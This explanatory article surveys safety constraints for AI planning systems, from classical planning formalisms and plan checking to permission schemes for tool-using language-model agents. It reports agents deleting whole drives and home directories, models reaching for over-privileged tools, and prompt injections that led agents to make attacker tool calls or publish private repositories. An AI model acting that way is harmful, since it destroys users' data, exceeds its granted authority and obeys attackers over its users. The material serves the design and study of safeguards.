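# Safety constraints on AI planning systems: restricting actions, checking plans and changing goals

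## How a planning agent works and where a constraint can be placed

A planning system is a program that works out a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. Delivery schedulers, household robots and software agents that run commands on a computer all do this. A safety constraint is a rule that stops such a system from reaching its goal by harmful means. Constraints are necessary because a planner accepts any sequence that ends in the goal, and people who state a goal rarely list everything they want to protect.

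*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) illustrates the problem for planning researchers with a software agent whose user told it to bring disk use below 90%. The agent did so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had copied to tape. (The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being and takes priority over obedience.) With a few numbers added, the scenario is small enough to work through by hand.

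### The planning task

Classical planning describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) represents a planning task as a tuple $\langle F, A, I, G \rangle$, where $F$ is the set of facts, $A$ the set of actions, $I$ the facts true at the start and $G$ the facts that make up the goal. A state is the set of facts true at one moment.

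Every action $a$ (older papers say "operator") has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent may take it, and effects, the changes it makes. The effects come in two sets, the facts that $a$ adds and the facts that it deletes. Taking $a$ in state $s$ gives the new state

$$\gamma(s,a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{DEL}(a)) \cup \mathrm{ADD}(a)$$

Applying an action removes its deleted facts from the state, then adds its added facts. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal. Each action has a cost, a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and the lowest-cost plan is optimal. If no sequence reaches the goal, the task is unsolvable. The facts and actions together form the domain model, which is the only information the planner has. If the model contains no fact for "irreplaceable", the search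 cannot take that property into account.

Now the disk. It is 95% full and must fall below 90%. Three files are within the agent's reach:

- paper.tex takes up 8 points of the disk. It is irreplaceable and has no backup.
- old.log takes up 3 points and is disposable.
- cache takes up 4 points and is disposable too.

The action delete(f) has the precondition that f is on the disk, and its effect is that f no longer is. The action archive(f) has the same precondition and adds the fact that f is on tape. It copies the file and leaves the original where it was, so it frees no space. Each action costs 1 step. More than 5 points have to go, which means that the goal holds exactly when paper.tex is gone or when old.log and cache are both gone. (The bare tuple allows only a list of facts as a goal; richer planning languages allow an "or", or a running total.)

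| Plan | Steps | Disk afterwards | paper.tex |
|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0 | 95% | on disk |
| delete(paper.tex) | 1 | 87% | lost |
| delete(old.log), delete(cache) | 2 | 88% | on disk |
| archive(paper.tex), delete(paper.tex) | 2 | 87% | on tape |

The agent has six possible first moves, and only one of them, deleting the manuscript, reaches the goal by itself. A planner that looks for the shortest plan therefore chooses that move. The planner has not malfunctioned, since its domain model is correct and it found the shortest plan. The two harmless plans are one step longer, and nothing in the goal would make the planner prefer them.

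The harmful plan and the last plan in the table both contain delete(paper.tex), but they differ in the step before it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) argues more generally that the safety of AI agents is a sequential decision problem, because harm arises from a series of actions and their consequences.

Classical planning is simple because it makes strong assumptions, which Weld and Etzioni list. The agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, it is the only cause of change, and each action happens all at once with entirely predictable effects. All of these assumptions can fail on a real disk. For example, another program might write to the log while the agent is planning, or the tape drive might jam halfway through a copy.

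### Reward, and agents that call tools

A Markov decision process is the usual model when actions have uncertain results. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, defines it as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number the agent receives for taking $a$ in $s$, and $\gamma$ (here a number, unrelated to the function above) is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent has a policy, which picks an action for every state, instead of a fixed plan. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define the return as the discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, and the optimal policy as the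 one with the highest expected return. Suppose the disk agent's only reward is 1 for getting below 90%, and the discount factor is 0.9. Deleting the manuscript earns the reward at once. Either harmless route earns it a step later, when it is worth 0.9 as much, so the optimal policy also deletes the manuscript.

A language-model agent that calls tools can be described the same way, except that it does not see the state. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) models such an agent with a partially observable Markov decision process. The language model is the policy, and each action is a text reply or a tool call. At each step the agent gets an observation, which for a tool call is typically the text the tool returns. In the disk example, the state is what the disk and the tape hold, while the agent may have only a directory listing. The listing shows file sizes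 but not whether a copy of paper.tex exists on tape, which the agent can learn only by querying the tape.

*State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) points out that web browsers and terminals come with no ready-made set of states. The same situation can be described correctly in many ways, and which description is useful depends on the goal. So before a formal rule can refer to a fact such as "backed up", a person or the agent has to construct it.

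Language models can also work on classical planning tasks, where the pattern of the disk example appears at scale. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,279 robot tasks with hidden dangers. In one, a robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can meet the goal by leaving the knife on the table or by shutting it in a drawer, which takes more steps. The models were given facts from which they could infer the danger, but no list of dangerous actions, and a deterministic program checked their plans. As in the disk example, the safe plan typically needed one more action than the unsafe one. On a harder subset of 1,044 tasks, the best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a valid plan only 0.4% of the time but produced a dangerous one between 28% and 29% of the time. These models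 date from November 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the difference between planning well and planning safely is likely to last. Five models completed over 90% of the tasks, and the share of their working plans that were also safe ranged from 48% to 81%.

Agents have already destroyed files while tidying up, though usually not for the same reason as the disk planner. In the AI Incident Database's *Antigravity IDE* entry, a user reports that Google's coding tool set out to clear a project cache in November 2025 and deleted his whole D: drive. Google said it was investigating. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an AI agent that wiped a developer's home directory while testing a clean-up script, because the test and the step that cleaned up after it used the same variable name. On the users' accounts, both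 agents' commands removed something other than the intended target, whereas the disk planner deletes exactly the file it selected. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case closer to the disk planner's, involving a coding agent that runs commands on a developer's machine. Asked to "clean up old branches", the agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched a pattern and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the local copies.

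### Five places for a constraint

A designer can place a constraint at five points between the statement of a task and the resulting change to the disk.

The earliest place to put a constraint is the domain model. In domain restriction, the designer can remove delete(paper.tex) from the set of actions, or add a precondition so that the agent may delete a file only when it is on tape. Defenders of this method claim that it cannot make matters worse, and Pozanco and colleagues prove a version of this claim. When preconditions are added, every plan that solves the new task also solves the old one, so the restriction cannot introduce new plans.

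An outcome constraint forbids a condition of the world, such as an irreplaceable file being lost with no copy left, rather than particular actions. The planner's search must avoid that condition, whichever action would cause it. Weld and Etzioni, whose method is of this kind, claim that a planner can respect such rules with modest extra computation, find a safe way to the goal if one exists, and refuse the goal if none does.

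With a plan filter, the planner runs without restrictions, and a separate check accepts or rejects the finished plan before the agent carries out any of it. In the disk example, the filter would reject the one-step plan and the planner would have to produce another. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) claim in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* that checking plans against safety rules cut the share of unsafe plans carried out under attack from over 92% to below 3%, without hurting performance on safe plans.

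A check can also examine each action just before the agent takes it. It then tests delete(paper.tex) against the tape's actual condition, which may differ from what the planner assumed. The strict form of this check is the shield, which blocks or replaces single actions. Its designers compute it in advance so that a safe continuation always remains. Alshiekh and colleagues claim that the shield ensures safety with minimum interference, forbidding an action only if the action could endanger safe behaviour.

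The remaining place for a constraint is the objective. The designer can attach a penalty to the loss of an irreplaceable file, and in the disk example any penalty larger than 1 step is enough to make the harmless plans score better. For a language model, the equivalent is training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness. Defenders of changing the objective claim that it lets an agent weigh a harm against a benefit, which a flat prohibition does not. Weld and Etzioni grant that utility functions, which rank states of the world by how good they are, can express more than their own constraints. They decided against utility functions because the planner must then look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, which in the worst case means examining every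 plan.

Deployed systems combine these. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fixed list allows tools that cannot modify anything, such as file search, and a second language model judges shell commands and other riskier actions one at a time. This check is not a shield in the strict sense, since nobody has computed that a safe continuation remains. The agent can also show its user a whole plan for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of single permission requests. The company thinks the low figure is a sign that users approve requests by reflex, which is plausible, but most single commands are harmless, and people reject plans for many reasons besides safety.

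### Two kinds of error

A missed violation is an unsafe plan or action that a check lets through, and a false rejection is a safe one that it blocks. For a filter on the disk agent, allowing delete(paper.tex) when there is no copy on tape would be a missed violation, and blocking delete(cache) would be a false rejection.

Reducing false rejections tends to increase missed violations, and Anthropic's figures for auto mode give one example. A fast first filter, set to block doubtful actions, stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check of the flagged actions cut false rejections to 0.4% but raised missed violations to 17%. The ordinary actions were 10,000 real tool calls by employees, but there were only 52 dangerous actions, so the 17% is a rough estimate. Human reviewers also make errors. In a later Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers each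 encountered one planted dangerous command. They caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check caught 89%. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects.

The same instruction can lead one system to accept something unsafe and another to refuse something safe. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to leave an oven on with its door open and to put an oven mitt on the counter. RoboGuard, the system of Ravichandran and colleagues, accepted the oven part. Another system, SafePlan, refused the whole request, including the part about the mitt. Taheri and colleagues were presenting a competing method, so they had reason to pick this example. Still, it shows how judging an instruction as a whole can force a choice between the two errors.

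A designer who cares only about missed violations can simply block every action. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a safety specification (the formal statement of what counts as safe) as a requirement that "something bad should never happen". More exactly, any run that violates the specification contains a point after which no continuation can repair the violation. In the disk example, that point is the deletion of the only copy of paper.tex. An agent that does nothing never reaches that point, so it never violates the specification, but it also leaves the disk 95% full.

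This is why safety figures need a measure of usefulness beside them. Zhang and colleagues count a plan as safe only if it also reaches the goal, so an idle agent scores zero. They also report a "safety intention" score without that condition, on which an idle agent would get a perfect score. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, scored 41.4% on safety intention but produced a working plan for only 0.5% of the tasks. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) also scores tool-using agents separately for safety and helpfulness. Even an idle agent's safety depends on the classical assumption that nothing else changes the world. If other programs keep writing to the disk, the disk fills up and whatever they were trying to save is lost.

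## Taking actions away or adding preconditions to them

Domain restriction changes the model that a planner searches without changing the planner itself. The case for it rests on the soundness of forward search, which the textbook *Automated Planning* proves. Forward search starts from the initial state, picks an action whose preconditions hold, computes the resulting state, and repeats until the goal is true. After each step, the computed state is exactly the one that the chosen actions would produce. Any plan it returns therefore solves the task as modelled, using only actions that the model contains, each taken when its preconditions hold. For example, the planner cannot return a plan that deletes a manuscript if no action in the model can delete one.

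A designer can prove that a condition will always hold by checking the actions one at a time. For example, if every irreplaceable file exists on disk or on tape at the start, and no action can make that condition false, then it stays true after any number of steps. This holds for any goal, so the designer can check the actions once, before any task arrives, whereas a plan filter has to check every new plan. A better planner does not weaken the guarantee, because it only searches the same set of plans faster.

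### Three restrictions on the disk agent

The crudest restriction removes delete from the model. A milder one keeps delete(f) but adds the precondition archived(f), which is true when f has a copy on tape. A third version requires archived(f) or disposable(f). Basic classical planning doesn't allow "or" in preconditions, but splitting delete into two actions, each with one of the preconditions, has the same effect. When the tape drive is offline, the agent cannot use archive.

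| Rule for delete(f) | Shortest plan, tape online | Shortest plan, tape offline |
|---|---|---|
| no restriction | delete(paper.tex), and the manuscript is lost | the same |
| delete removed | none | none |
| archived(f) | archive(paper.tex), delete(paper.tex) | none |
| archived(f) or disposable(f) | the plan above, or delete(old.log), delete(cache) | delete(old.log), delete(cache) |

Without delete, the manuscript is safe and the agent is useless for this task.

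With the precondition archived(f), clearing the log and the cache takes four steps, because the agent must first copy each worthless file to tape. The shortest plan is therefore to back up the manuscript, paper.tex, and delete it from the disk. No data is lost, but a user who finds the manuscript only on tape may be annoyed. If the tape drive is offline, the precondition also stops the agent from deleting the unneeded cache, which is a false rejection.

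The third rule avoids both problems, but somebody has to add facts that label old.log and cache as disposable. If they label paper.tex disposable by mistake, the planner will delete it in one step. The designer also has to repeat the precondition on every other action that can destroy a file, such as one that overwrites it.

Adding preconditions does not remove the need for the underlying reasoning, at least when the agent lacks information. *Validating Generalized Plans in the Presence of Incomplete Information* (Winslett, 1987) considers an agent that has a general plan and must use it without passing through certain forbidden states, such as getting to the airport in time without speeding. The agent can add the new constraint to the preconditions of every operator, or it can try to prove that the constraint holds in every possible world that could arise during the plan, from any starting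 state consistent with what it knows. Winslett found the two approaches very similar in computational complexity (how the work grows with the size of the problem).

For the disk agent, the precondition archived(paper.tex) is easy to write, but an agent that sees only a directory listing must still work out whether the file is archived in every case the agent cannot rule out. So domain restriction has no obvious computational advantage here, though the argument from soundness does not depend on one.

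### Planning task shielding

People who write preconditions by hand leave gaps, and a planner can look for them. In planning task shielding, a method proposed by Pozanco and colleagues, the designer gives a planner the forbidden state as its goal. (The method is unrelated to shields that block single actions at run time.) Any plan the planner finds shows how the forbidden state can be reached, while a proof that no plan exists shows that the domain is safe with respect to that state. Security researchers had already used planners this way, but an expert had to read each plan and patch the domain by hand. Pozanco and colleagues automate the patching and look for the smallest set of edits that makes the forbidden state unreachable.

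The running example is an approval workflow with three actions. Submission completes an application once the documents are in, direct approval grants a completed application, and escalation deals with clients who raise concerns. No application should end up both approved and escalated, but a planner given that forbidden state as its goal can reach it by submitting, escalating and then approving an application. One repair gives direct approval the precondition that the client is safe. Another removes "escalated" from the effects of escalation.

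A single edit adds or removes one fact in an action's preconditions, added facts or deleted facts. Pozanco and colleagues need only three kinds, where $a'$ is the edited version of action $a$:

- adding a precondition, so that $\mathrm{PRE}(a) \subseteq \mathrm{PRE}(a')$
- removing an added fact, so that $\mathrm{ADD}(a') \subseteq \mathrm{ADD}(a)$
- adding a deleted fact, so that $\mathrm{DEL}(a) \subseteq \mathrm{DEL}(a')$

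Added preconditions never create a plan, and the same proof covers the other two kinds of edit. Take any plan that solves the edited task and run the same actions in the original task. The first action's preconditions hold, because the edited version required everything the original requires and possibly more. Afterwards the original task has every fact that the edited task has, and perhaps some extra ones, because the edited action adds no more and deletes no less. Extra facts cannot block the next action, since preconditions only ask for facts to be present. The same reasoning carries through to the last step, where the original state contains everything in the edited state, including the goal. Writing $\Pi$ for the set of plans that solve a task, $P$ for the original task and $P'$ for the edited one,

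$$\Pi(P') \subseteq \Pi(P)$$

The proof assumes that no precondition or goal requires a fact to be absent. Suppose delete(f) required that f is *not* marked as protected. If an edit removed "protected" from the effects of the marking action, the agent could delete files that marking used to protect. Designers can avoid this by writing "unprotected" as a separate fact.

Within that limit, the result addresses a real worry about manual repairs, that a fix in one place may make an accident possible somewhere else. These edits cannot create new plans that lead to an accident. But the proof applies to any goal, including useful ones, so the edits can only shrink the set of useful plans or leave it unchanged.

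Pozanco and colleagues offer three ways of finding the edits. The first, ALLMIN, lists every loop-free plan that reaches the forbidden state. It then solves an optimisation problem (a mixed-integer linear program) for the fewest edits that leave at least one step of every plan impossible to carry out. For a plan $\pi$ of length $|\pi|$, the constraint is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{enabled}_{\pi,i} \le |\pi| - 1$$

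where $\mathrm{enabled}_{\pi,i}$ is 1 if the agent can take step $i$ and 0 if it cannot. Reaching the goal counts as a final step, so an edit can also block a plan by spoiling its result.

The second way is to search through sets of edits. The program applies some edits and calls the planner. If the planner still finds a plan that reaches the forbidden state, the program next considers only edits that change an action in that plan and make the plan fail. Breadth-first search tries all single edits before any pair, so its first solution has the fewest edits. Depth-first search keeps adding edits to one set before trying others, which is usually faster, but its first solution may have more edits than necessary.

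AGA, short for action goal achievers, does no search. For each fact in the forbidden state that is not true at the start, it counts the actions that add that fact. It then picks the fact with the fewest such actions and removes it from the effects of all those actions.

The evaluation used 90 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each. Forty were synthetic, with 8 to 64 routes to the forbidden state, and 50 were small versions of standard planning puzzles.

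| Method | Problems solved, of 90 | Fewest edits guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| AGA | 90 | no |
| ALLMIN, listing 100 plans | 49 | no |
| Depth-first search, up to 15 edits | 43 | no |
| Breadth-first search | 42 | yes |
| ALLMIN, listing up to 10,000 plans | 40 | yes, if the list is complete |

The full version of ALLMIN solved all 40 synthetic problems and none of the standard ones, which usually have too many plans to list. Pozanco and colleagues expect real systems to have only a few routes to a flawed state, and if they are right, the synthetic problems represent real systems better. On the largest of these, ALLMIN needed 40 edits and about 17 minutes, while AGA needed 64 edits and 11 seconds. They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, guided by the guess that longer plans and slower solving mean a task is close to unsolvable. It did no better than the simpler searches.

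These results show that the methods can break a task. They do not show whether the system is any good afterwards, because the number of edits is a poor measure of the damage. The disk example makes this easy to see. The formalism can only ask for facts to be true, so let delete(paper.tex) add the fact gone(paper.tex), and let uncopied(paper.tex) be true until archive(paper.tex) deletes it. The forbidden state contains both facts. At least four single edits to delete(paper.tex) put it out of reach:

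- *Add the precondition archived(paper.tex).* Both harmless plans survive.
- *Add the precondition gone(paper.tex).* Only this action can make the file gone, so the agent can never take it. The plan that archives the manuscript and then deletes it no longer works.
- *Add uncopied(paper.tex) to the facts that the action deletes.* In the model, deleting the file now guarantees that a copy exists. That is a good repair if an engineer replaces the delete command with one that copies the file first. Otherwise it is a false statement about the disk.
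- *Remove gone(paper.tex) from the facts that the action adds.* The model no longer records the loss. If it tracks free space separately, the planner will still choose delete(paper.tex), and the manuscript will still disappear.

Each of these four repairs is a single edit, so all four are optimal by number of edits. AGA, the only method that solved all 90 problems, would choose the last, which is the only one of the four that protects nothing. AGA ignores uncopied(paper.tex) because that fact is true at the start, and delete(paper.tex) is the only action that adds gone(paper.tex).

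Editing an effect makes more sense in the approval workflow, where the firm may be able to rewrite the software so that escalation behaves differently. A designer who cannot change the real system should allow only added preconditions, a restriction that Pozanco and colleagues' definition allows.

Some preconditions disable an action altogether, and the programs found several. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, one proposed repair required block d to be on top of itself. In a satellite problem, tree search required an instrument to be calibrated already before it could be calibrated, and no other action could calibrate it. Pozanco and colleagues point out these cases and suggest excluding such edits from the permitted set. They also propose changing fewer actions or using fewer facts as further objectives, but neither measures how many useful plans survive. A designer could instead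 list some ordinary tasks and require that each remain solvable.

### Restrictions that a planner does not need

Designers can also make the mistake of restricting a domain that was already safe. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) traced this mistake to the checking methods of the time, which left out the planner's goal. These methods used a model checker, a program that searches the states a system can reach for one that breaks a rule. Without the goal, the checker could return a sequence of actions that breaks the rule but doesn't achieve the goal, which no sound planner would return as a plan. Designers who treated such a result as a real fault would restrict the domain unnecessarily and might introduce an actual fault.

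The main example is a cave-diving puzzle. A diver can carry up to four oxygen tanks and uses one for every swim and every photograph. The safety rule is that the diver must never be away from the entrance without a full tank within reach. An ordinary check immediately finds a violation in which the diver prepares one tank, enters the water and swims to the first chamber, where they are stranded. A designer might respond by requiring four full tanks before any dive, although photographing the first chamber and swimming back takes only three. But the violating sequence achieves neither part of the planner's goal, which is to have the photograph and to have the diver back on the surface.

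Goal-constrained verification asks a narrower question. Let $p$ be the safety rule, $g$ the goal, and $F$ the operator "at some point". Shrinah and Eder give the checker the property

$$p' = \neg\,(F(\neg p) \land F(g))$$

which fails only if some run breaks the rule and also reaches the goal. They block all actions once the goal is true, because a planner would stop there. With this setup, neither the model checker Spin nor the planner MIPS-XXL found a violation in the diving domain, so for that goal the domain needed no restriction.

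The answer holds for only one goal at a time. When Shrinah and Eder left the return to the surface out of the goal, both tools found a plan in which the diver takes the photograph and drowns. They regard that goal as illegitimate, which is fair for a puzzle with fixed goals, but real users often leave things out of their goals. The method therefore loses the main advantage of domain restriction, which is that the designer can establish safety before any task arrives. Shrinah and Eder reply that many applications have only a few kinds of goal, so a designer could check each. They also assume a planner that never adds unnecessary steps to its plans.

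The check would correctly flag delete(paper.tex) when the disk agent's goal is to free space. If the goal is instead to have paper.tex on tape, the check would find nothing wrong with the same unrestricted domain, because the agent cannot copy a file it has already deleted. A sound planner needs no restriction for that goal, but an agent that sometimes takes pointless steps, such as a language model, does need one.

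### Tools and permissions of language-model agents

For a language-model agent, restricting the domain means limiting the tools it can call. The usual guide is the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the authority its job requires. Developers have often ignored this principle. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has the same access to every tool, whether or not the current task requires that tool. The companies that provide agents advise users to turn on tools only as needed, which leaves users to limit access themselves.

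Soundness does not carry over to these agents, because a language model can write any command, including one that its instructions forbid, whereas a classical planner cannot propose an action outside its model. The program that carries out the calls therefore has to enforce the restriction. In Claude Code, users can write rules that allow a tool, deny it, or make the program ask first. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces these rules, while instructions in the prompt only influence what the model tries to do. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build their own agents, a deny rule holds even in the mode that bypasses permission checks. A deny rule is thus close to removing an action from the domain, except that a general tool such as a command line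 may offer another way to the same result.

Whether a rule applies can depend on who wrote it. According to Docker's *Permissions*, the documentation for another agent system, the mode a user chooses overrides any rule from the agent's author that makes the program ask first. A user who picks the autonomous mode may therefore switch off a safeguard they haven't read.

If developers leave powerful tools in place, they have to trust the model to pick the least powerful one that works, and some models often don't. For *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated scenarios with six tools each, three with limited powers and three with broader ones, and checked that every tool could do the job alone. For example, a model might answer a question about a calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar, or with one that can also read the user's email and files.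 Six of the eleven models tested used a broader tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%.

This got worse when the researchers made the limited tools return temporary faults such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 reached for a broader tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Switching tools after two failures is natural, and outside a simulation the limited tools might really be broken. It therefore makes sense to remove broader tools that the task never needs, since the agent is otherwise most likely to use them when things are already going wrong.

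Removing whole tools is a blunt method, as the disk agent without a delete tool showed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates several levels at which a designer can apply least privilege: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step may use a tool, which arguments the tool accepts, how much data comes back, and how much authority a helper agent inherits. A rule on arguments could let the disk agent delete files only in the cache folder. The paper also argues that researchers should judge these controls by false denials and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends combining a role assigned during planning, which sets the most an agent may ever do, with a narrower set of tools for each task.

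Preconditions have a direct counterpart too. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe each tool by its preconditions and effects, as in classical planning, and give the risky tools extra preconditions that stand for authorization. If $R$ is the set of facts a tool needs in order to work, $\alpha$ the set of authorizations and $s$ the current state, the agent can see the tool only when

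$$R \subseteq s \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha \subseteq s$$

For example, send_email stays hidden until the fact recipient_confirmed is true. If an authorization is missing, the system shows the agent a tool that can obtain it. If no tool can obtain it, the system hides all risky tools and asks a person to step in. Similarly, the disk planner finds no plan when the tape is offline.

Iyer and Babu tested this against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that the agent reads. They ran seven models through 240 attacks each. With a filter that showed only tools useful for the next step, every model made the attacker's call in 25% of attacks. With the authorization check added, none did, and the models still completed every task that needed a risky tool. These figures are weak evidence about the models themselves, because a quarter of the test tasks contained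 a dangerous shortcut that the simpler filter left visible, and no model can call a tool that the program withholds. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works as designed in a simulated setting that its inventors built.

The same experiment shows that such a check can easily block useful work. The system chooses a route to the goal by adding up the number of steps and a penalty for risk, and only afterwards hides the unauthorized tools. When Iyer and Babu set the penalty too low, the system chose the dangerous shortcut, hid the tool that the shortcut required, and got stuck. Half of the tasks that needed authorization failed at this setting, while none failed with a higher penalty.

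The defence also depends on where the authorizations come from. If the text of an email can make recipient_confirmed true, an attacker can write that text, and Iyer and Babu found that the defence then fails. In their benchmark, the fact that permits deleting a file comes from the tool that reads the file. They specify that the approval must come from verified metadata or the user, never from the file's contents. If a developer overlooked this condition, reading a file would be enough to authorize deleting it.

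### Permissions for tasks that change

In the classical argument, the designer fixes the set of actions before any task arrives. This is difficult for general-purpose agents because their tasks vary so much. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. With a common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access. It needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository. Attackers can exploit this extra access. In one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

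A token limited to reading that one repository would have stopped the attack. But the user may next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and then to work on a different repository. If the agent has to ask for permission every time, users may approve without thinking, or grant broad access to get on with their work.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. For example, if one agent may label files as disposable and another may delete disposable files, together they can destroy paper.tex, though neither could do so alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations at design time, across all the agents in an organisation, so that engineers can redesign the permissions or add an approval step. Planning task shielding is similar in that it also searches for a sequence of actions that leads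 to the accident before anyone carries it out.

Parkinson and colleagues propose to let permissions stretch and then return to a small baseline. An agent could acquire more authority for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner, and would pay for it from a budget that refills. The price depends on how powerful the permission is (they suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering) and on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. One such combination is handling untrusted input, seeing sensitive data and being able to send data out or change things, all in one session. If $\varphi$ is the share of the combination that the session already has, the price is multiplied by

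$$s = \frac{1}{1 - \varphi}$$

The multiplier is 1.5 if a session has one of the three properties and 3 if it has two. The system always refuses to add the third. A session keeps a property after the permission that introduced it expires, because the agent may retain what it read.

The proposal's forbidden combinations work like removed actions, and its prices work like penalties, giving the planner a reason to prefer a route that needs less authority. Parkinson and colleagues have published a design but no experiments, so it is not known whether language models would respond to the prices. The outer limits do not rely on the model's cooperation, because a separate program issues the credentials and can withhold them.

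## Forbidding outcomes and letting the planner find a safe route

A designer can write a single outcome constraint, for example that every irreplaceable file must exist on disk or on tape, instead of attaching a precondition to every action that can destroy a file. The constraint covers deleting a file, overwriting it and emptying the folder that contains it. It also covers any action an engineer adds later, provided the domain model records that the action destroys a file. The designer doesn't have to decide how the agent will comply, because the planner can look for another way to reach the goal.

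*Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2023) extends Tumato, a planner for robots, so that designers can declare unsafe states directly. In the original version, they had to list each combination of state and action that could lead to danger, which the paper argues invites mistakes and makes the list hard to update when the specification changes.

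### The dont-disturb constraint

Weld and Etzioni worked out how a classical planner can respect such rules. Their constraint has the form dont-disturb($C$), where $C$ is a logical sentence. Put in terms of the disk example, their rule for files is

$$\text{dont-disturb}(\text{archived}(f) \lor \text{ondisk}(f))$$

where $f$ stands for any file. The agent must not cause a file to be missing from both tape and disk.

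For the exact definition, let $W_0$ describe the world at the start and $W_j$ the world after the plan's $j$-th action. Let $\theta$ be a substitution, which puts particular objects in place of variables (here, paper.tex in place of $f$). A plan of $n$ actions satisfies the constraint when, for every $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every $\theta$,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta$$

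The symbol $\models$ means that the description on the left implies the sentence on the right. Whatever was true of a file at the start must still be true after every step.

This is weaker than requiring that $C$ always hold. In Weld and Etzioni's example, $C$ is the condition that other users cannot read any files belonging to a user named Gore, but one of those files is already readable when the agent starts. The agent must not expose any more of Gore's files, but it does not have to protect that one.

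Weld and Etzioni chose the weaker form so that constraints can never contradict each other. If constraints require certain things to be true, no general procedure can decide whether any behaviour satisfies all of them. An agent can always satisfy dont-disturb constraints by doing nothing, because that leaves every true sentence true. Constraints that protect "$f$ is compressed" and "$f$ is not compressed" may look contradictory, but the agent satisfies both by leaving each file as it found it. Together, the constraints may still block every route to a goal, in which case the agent should refuse the goal, since dont-disturb overrides direct orders.

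Because the definition compares against the starting state, it does not protect a file that the agent creates during the plan, which is on neither disk nor tape at the start. This is convenient for temporary files, but an agent that records a meeting early in a long plan may later delete the only recording.

### Four responses to a threat

Weld and Etzioni's planner works backwards. It picks an action that achieves the goal, then looks for actions that achieve the first action's preconditions, and so on. Before it adds an action to the plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and computes the circumstances in which the effect would break the constraint. For example, if the constraint is $P \lor Q$ and the effect makes $P$ false, the answer is $\neg Q$, because the constraint survives as long as $Q$ is true. If there are no such circumstances, the planner adds the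 action. Otherwise it has four options:

- *Disavow.* If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it. An example is deleting a file that is already gone.
- *Confront.* Some effects happen only under a condition. Suppose that clearing the temporary folder destroys paper.tex only if the manuscript is in that folder. The planner can add the subgoal that the manuscript be somewhere else by then.
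- *Evade.* The planner can add steps to ensure that the dangerous circumstances do not hold after the action. In the example with $P$ and $Q$, it would make sure that $Q$ is true.
- *Refuse.* The planner leaves the action out and backtracks to find another.

Weld and Etzioni apply this to an agent that wants to free disk space by deleting paper.tex. Deletion removes the file from the disk, which breaks the constraint if the file is not on tape. The planner can't disavow this effect, because the file exists at the start, or confront it, because deletion is unconditional. It must either evade the harm by archiving the file first or refuse to use the action.

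If the tape drive is offline, the planner finds no plan, as with the precondition archived($f$), unless the designer adds "or disposable($f$)" to the rule.

The test itself is fast, taking time proportional to $ec$ for an action with $e$ effects and a constraint with $c$ literals (single facts or their negations). Refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the starting state, and confronting takes time proportional to the length of the condition. Evading takes as long as regression, which is working out what must be true before an action for something to be true after it.

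The effect on total search time is harder to predict. Each refusal leaves the planner fewer options to explore, which may save time. But the remaining safe plans may be much longer, and if there are none, the planner may never stop searching.

Weld and Etzioni also qualify the claim that the planner will find a safe plan if one exists. The planner may consider an action before deciding which objects it applies to, and the test can then be so cautious that the planner misses a safe plan. They thought avoiding these false rejections would take exponential time in the worst case.

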